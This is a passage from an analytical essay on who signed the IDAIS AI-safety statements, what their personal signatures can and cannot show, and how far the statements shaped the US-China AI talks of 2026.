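Academics are the largest group at every meeting, but many signatories fit more than one category. Tang Jie, who signed in Venice, was chief scientist of Zhipu AI and a professor at Tsinghua. Sam Bowman, who also signed there, worked at Anthropic and was an associate professor at New York University. All four company signatories in Beijing came from Chinese firms, so no employee of a Western AI company signed the statement that set out the red lines.

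Some of the details listed beside signatories' names are more recent than their signatures. The Beijing list credits Hinton with a Nobel Prize that he won seven months after the meeting, and places Hadfield at Johns Hopkins University, although FAR.AI called her a University of Toronto professor at the time. IDAIS does not explain why three people besides Fu Ying have no post beside their names: Dan Baer and Benjamin Prud'homme, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, and Maria Eitel, who signed in Shanghai.

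Records also differ on who signed. AI Safety in China counted UK government officials among the Beijing signatories, but the list contains none. The organisers have at times credited Conor McGurk of SAIF with signing in Beijing, which would make 25 names there, and Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song with signing in Venice, which would make 33. None of the three is on the separate list for the relevant meeting. Zhang was certainly in Venice. FAR.AI names him as one of the conveners, and Gardels and Portside both print a photograph of him with the other three. He may well have signed and been left off the list by mistake, but the photograph doesn't prove that he signed, and there is even less evidence that Song did.

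The hardest signatories to classify work for public bodies. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, was assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed in Beijing and Venice, is listed as head of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, but he is also a professor at Nanyang Technological University and could reasonably have signed as an academic.

Karine Perset signed in Oxford. CHAI's 2023 release gave her name without a post, so only later readers saw her described, on the organisers' site, as acting head of the AI division at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. In Shanghai, Wei Kai and Hu Naying signed as staff of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under China's industry ministry. Unlike Ong's agency, they do not regulate anyone, but they work for the state.

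*Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from the government-backed Singapore AI Safety Institute, also lists Ong and Hu with the same employers, but the names and posts alone don't show whether they took part in the same capacity as at IDAIS. Yao and Zeng Yi, a Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher who signed the first three IDAIS statements, also signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which does address this in a note below the names: affiliations "are listed for identification only, and do not imply institutional endorsement". A similar note under the Venice list would make clear that Ong was not signing for her agency, but not whether the agency had approved her signature.

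## What a personal signature cannot show or secure

People who sign in a personal capacity can still need permission to attend. Nobody has said publicly whether Ong's agency approved her signature in Venice. The same uncertainty applies to most of the Chinese signatories, whose universities, institutes and companies operate under closer state supervision than their Western counterparts.

### Independence from the state

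Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer links to their government, on average, than American ones. This might limit what they could say and change how others interpreted it. The guide's footnotes give two reasons: the Chinese state has more political influence over universities and companies, and it is more involved in developing advanced AI. This was a forecast about such meetings in general, not a finding about any IDAIS signatory.

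Chinese public universities generally require staff to get approval before they travel abroad for work, so the professors who went to Oxford and Venice probably had their employers' consent. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that the Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would disclose confidential information, or that the US might detain one of them as a bargaining chip. Anyone who still went had to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards whom they had met. The advice did not end Chinese participation in IDAIS, which has never met in the United States. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang both signed the London statement a year later. But if the report is right, the Chinese government wants to know what its AI specialists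 say to foreigners.

Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a Chinese expert agrees with the government or is following it. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the newsletter AI Safety in China collected several experts' views on President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, wanted technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to share reports of safety incidents. The newsletter's editors note that such views are not official policy. However, the views appeared within days of the government's announcement of official AI talks, and the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, had just described AI safety as a challenge that both countries share. The experts may have helped to persuade the government, followed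 it, or reached the same view independently.

A signature is better evidence of independence when the text goes further than the signatory's government would. The Beijing statement's demand for international audits, with market access at stake, may be an example. Cai wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" assessment frameworks that the United States alone had defined. An international audit would differ from an American one but would still let foreigners judge Chinese rules, so the Chinese signatories who endorsed it were probably not just repeating an official position.

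State ties can also help a participant get heard in government, as they did for Soviet scientists at Pugwash. Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, nearly two years after she signed in Beijing. As a former vice minister, she knows how to make the same argument to Chinese officials. Her connections make her signature weaker evidence of independent Chinese opinion, but they probably make her more useful for getting the dialogue's views heard in Beijing.

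Western signatories may need permission too. Guest and colleagues warn that institutions that fear technical insights will leak to rivals may stop their staff from attending. An engineer at an American AI company who signs in a personal capacity may have first cleared the trip with a manager.

### Authority over companies and governments

Even a chief executive's signature may change little at his company. Zhipu does not appear to have announced that it would spend the share of its research budget on safety that its chief executive, Zhang Peng, called for in Beijing. The company itself promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but it was not among the twelve companies that METR, a US group that evaluates AI models, counted in 2025 as having published frontier safety policies.

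Anthropic, whose employee Sam Bowman signed in Venice, is a more recent case. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. It set up Project Glasswing to help other organisations protect their systems. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries but included no Chinese institutions, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

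None of this broke a promise, because the Venice signatories had not asked companies to share their models. But anyone who took Bowman's signature as a sign of how Anthropic would treat Chinese institutions would have been wrong.

By June, Anthropic was no longer making the decision alone. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to both models, and the company withdrew Fable from public use. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved US users.

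Officials with relevant expertise may not be able to commit their governments either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, knows most about testing advanced models but cannot block a release. US security agencies have more power but less testing experience. China has many agencies with an interest in AI, but none has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of the most advanced systems.

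This gap is also the best reason to listen to people who sign only for themselves. If the officials with authority do not understand the models well, scientists can supply the knowledge they lack.

High office does not guarantee a binding commitment either. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement, and that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each thought the policy sensible for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. Still, unlike a professor, a president commands the people who would carry out the policy.

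### Risks to the people who sign

Some observers may see a scientist who meets counterparts from a rival country as disloyal. Guest and colleagues warn that this could damage participants' careers and credibility, and that a badly run dialogue could reduce the influence of people who care about safety. American Pugwash scientists faced such suspicion when a Senate subcommittee portrayed them as dupes.

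The Logan Act adds a remote legal risk for US citizens. Congress passed it after George Logan, a Quaker doctor and Pennsylvania politician, travelled to Paris on his own initiative in 1798 to try to end an undeclared naval war between France and the United States. The maximum penalty is now three years in prison. Only two indictments under the Act are on record, and neither led to a conviction. In 1803 a grand jury indicted Francis Flournoy, a Kentucky farmer who had written a newspaper article in favour of a separate western nation allied with France. In 1852 another grand jury indicted Jonas Levy, a merchant who had urged the president of Mexico to reject a railway treaty that the US government wanted.

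Besides disputes with the United States, the Act covers contact with foreign officials that is intended "to defeat the measures of the United States". The scientists who presented the red lines in Beijing wanted to influence Chinese officials, but asking China to restrain its own AI developers does not defeat any American measure. A participant who encouraged those officials to resist US export controls on chips would have a weaker case. Guest and colleagues advise facilitators to keep discussions on AI and away from the wider relationship between the countries, which would help to avoid such conversations.

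The Act has produced no convictions in more than two centuries, so an American signatory has more to fear from an accusation than from a trial. Politicians have often accused opponents of breaking it. In 2019 President Trump said that John Kerry, a former secretary of state, should be prosecuted over his contacts with Iran.

Chinese participants are subject to China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, which since July 2023 has extended the definition of spying beyond state secrets to other documents and data that bear on national security. A conversation about how a company tests its models could come closer to meeting that definition than a general discussion of red lines.

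Organisers can reduce some of these risks. Guest and colleagues suggest inviting people from other countries, so that a meeting looks less like private diplomacy between Americans and Chinese. But they also note that, of the other eight countries in the top ten for AI research output, all except India are clear US allies, so adding experts from elsewhere can make a meeting look weighted against China. They also recommend meeting in neutral countries such as Singapore and Switzerland. IDAIS has had signatories from Canada, Ireland and Singapore, but it has met only in China and in two US allies, Britain and Italy.

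The risk seems to have been small for the most eminent signatories. Bengio, who has signed IDAIS statements alongside Chinese scientists since 2023, now co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that Bengio and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations in the panel's first report because doing so would politicise its evidence. He can still make recommendations in texts he signs as an individual. A Turing Award winner in Montreal has little to lose from a hostile article, but a young American researcher who hopes to work for the government might have to explain signing the same statement in an application for security clearance.

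### Looking for influence in official texts

Governments can also ignore a statement. In the Brookings podcast, Ryan Hass said he had met scepticism about Track II dialogues both in government and since leaving it. R. David Edelman answered that officials have little time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies", so they rely on outsiders for expertise and more creative ideas. He accepted that a Track II dialogue can never claim more access than official talks, but hoped it would offer better ideas than would otherwise be available.

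Edelman is a former official, and his account of how influence might work is credible. But he has a stake in the answer, and he did not name an idea that a government had taken from the Brookings dialogue.

The phrase "red lines" is a useful test of IDAIS's influence, because it is distinctive and the Beijing signatories gave it a specific meaning. Two months after their meeting, companies at the Seoul summit promised to set thresholds at which the risks from a model would become intolerable. The idea is similar, but each company sets its own thresholds, and Anthropic had already published a policy of this kind in September 2023, a month before the first IDAIS meeting. The Seoul promises are therefore weak evidence that governments or companies were following the Beijing statement.

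The phrase "red lines" did spread, mostly among people outside government. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Bengio and Hinton, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines and asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The US–China digital economy dialogue took up the phrase a month later.

By 2026 other experts were using "red lines" mainly to mean limits on how states use AI, whereas the Beijing signatories wanted limits on what AI systems can do. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said the two countries should agree on red lines for AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, because a total ban there was unrealistic. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggested that the governments could define red lines for cyber operations, model theft and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander thought even Triolo's proposal was too ambitious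 for the next phase of official talks, and would leave red lines until the two sides had built some trust.

Similar content is even weaker evidence of influence than similar wording. China's official AI Safety Governance Framework lists misuse in the nuclear, biological and chemical domains, according to Asia Society, and one of the Beijing red lines concerns weapons of mass destruction. But many people were worried about such weapons before the Beijing meeting. Stronger evidence would be a government document that cites the statement, or an official who remembers using it, as Jerome Wiesner remembered his Pugwash contacts.

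### The official talks of 2026

The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander say the talks failed because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society's analysts think both governments relied on generalists and brought too little technical knowledge. The talks did not resume until Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue during Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

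The timing makes it doubtful that IDAIS-London deserves the credit, even though its signatories had raised the same worry about non-state actors a month earlier. Tsinghua AIR did not post the London statement until after the presidents had met. Anthropic announced Mythos ten days before the London meeting began, and MacCarthy and Schonander call that announcement the "turning point" in the push to restart talks. The scientists and the two governments may have been reacting to the same model. There is no public evidence that anyone from the London meeting briefed officials before the summit, though someone could have done so privately.

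Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks. That period had passed by 21 July, when Reuters first reported plans for the dialogue, according to Asia Times. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes exchanges on AI during trade consultations in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington.

At that summit the governments established the dialogue and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither quoted passage mentions red lines or IDAIS. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts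 valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

The incident channel is the closest match to anything in an IDAIS statement, since the Venice proposal for emergency preparedness included incident reporting. But Xiao and Cai had both called in May 2026 for ways to communicate about AI incidents, and some commentators compared the channel to a much older model, the Cold War "red telephone". The Venice proposal was also much more demanding. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel.

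On 10 November Bessent described the next steps in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which also runs the digital economy dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His choice of audience suggests that officials and the organisers of unofficial dialogues know each other, but it isn't evidence that he took the idea from them. Trump, by contrast, had said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. A week after Bessent's speech, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain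 Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) paraphrases Trump as opposing global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not describe a specific safety mechanism. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

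That understanding resembles the 2024 declaration on nuclear weapons more than any IDAIS text, because none of the five Beijing red lines requires human control of military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work. It is unclear whether the AI talks planned for November took place separately from the summit. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
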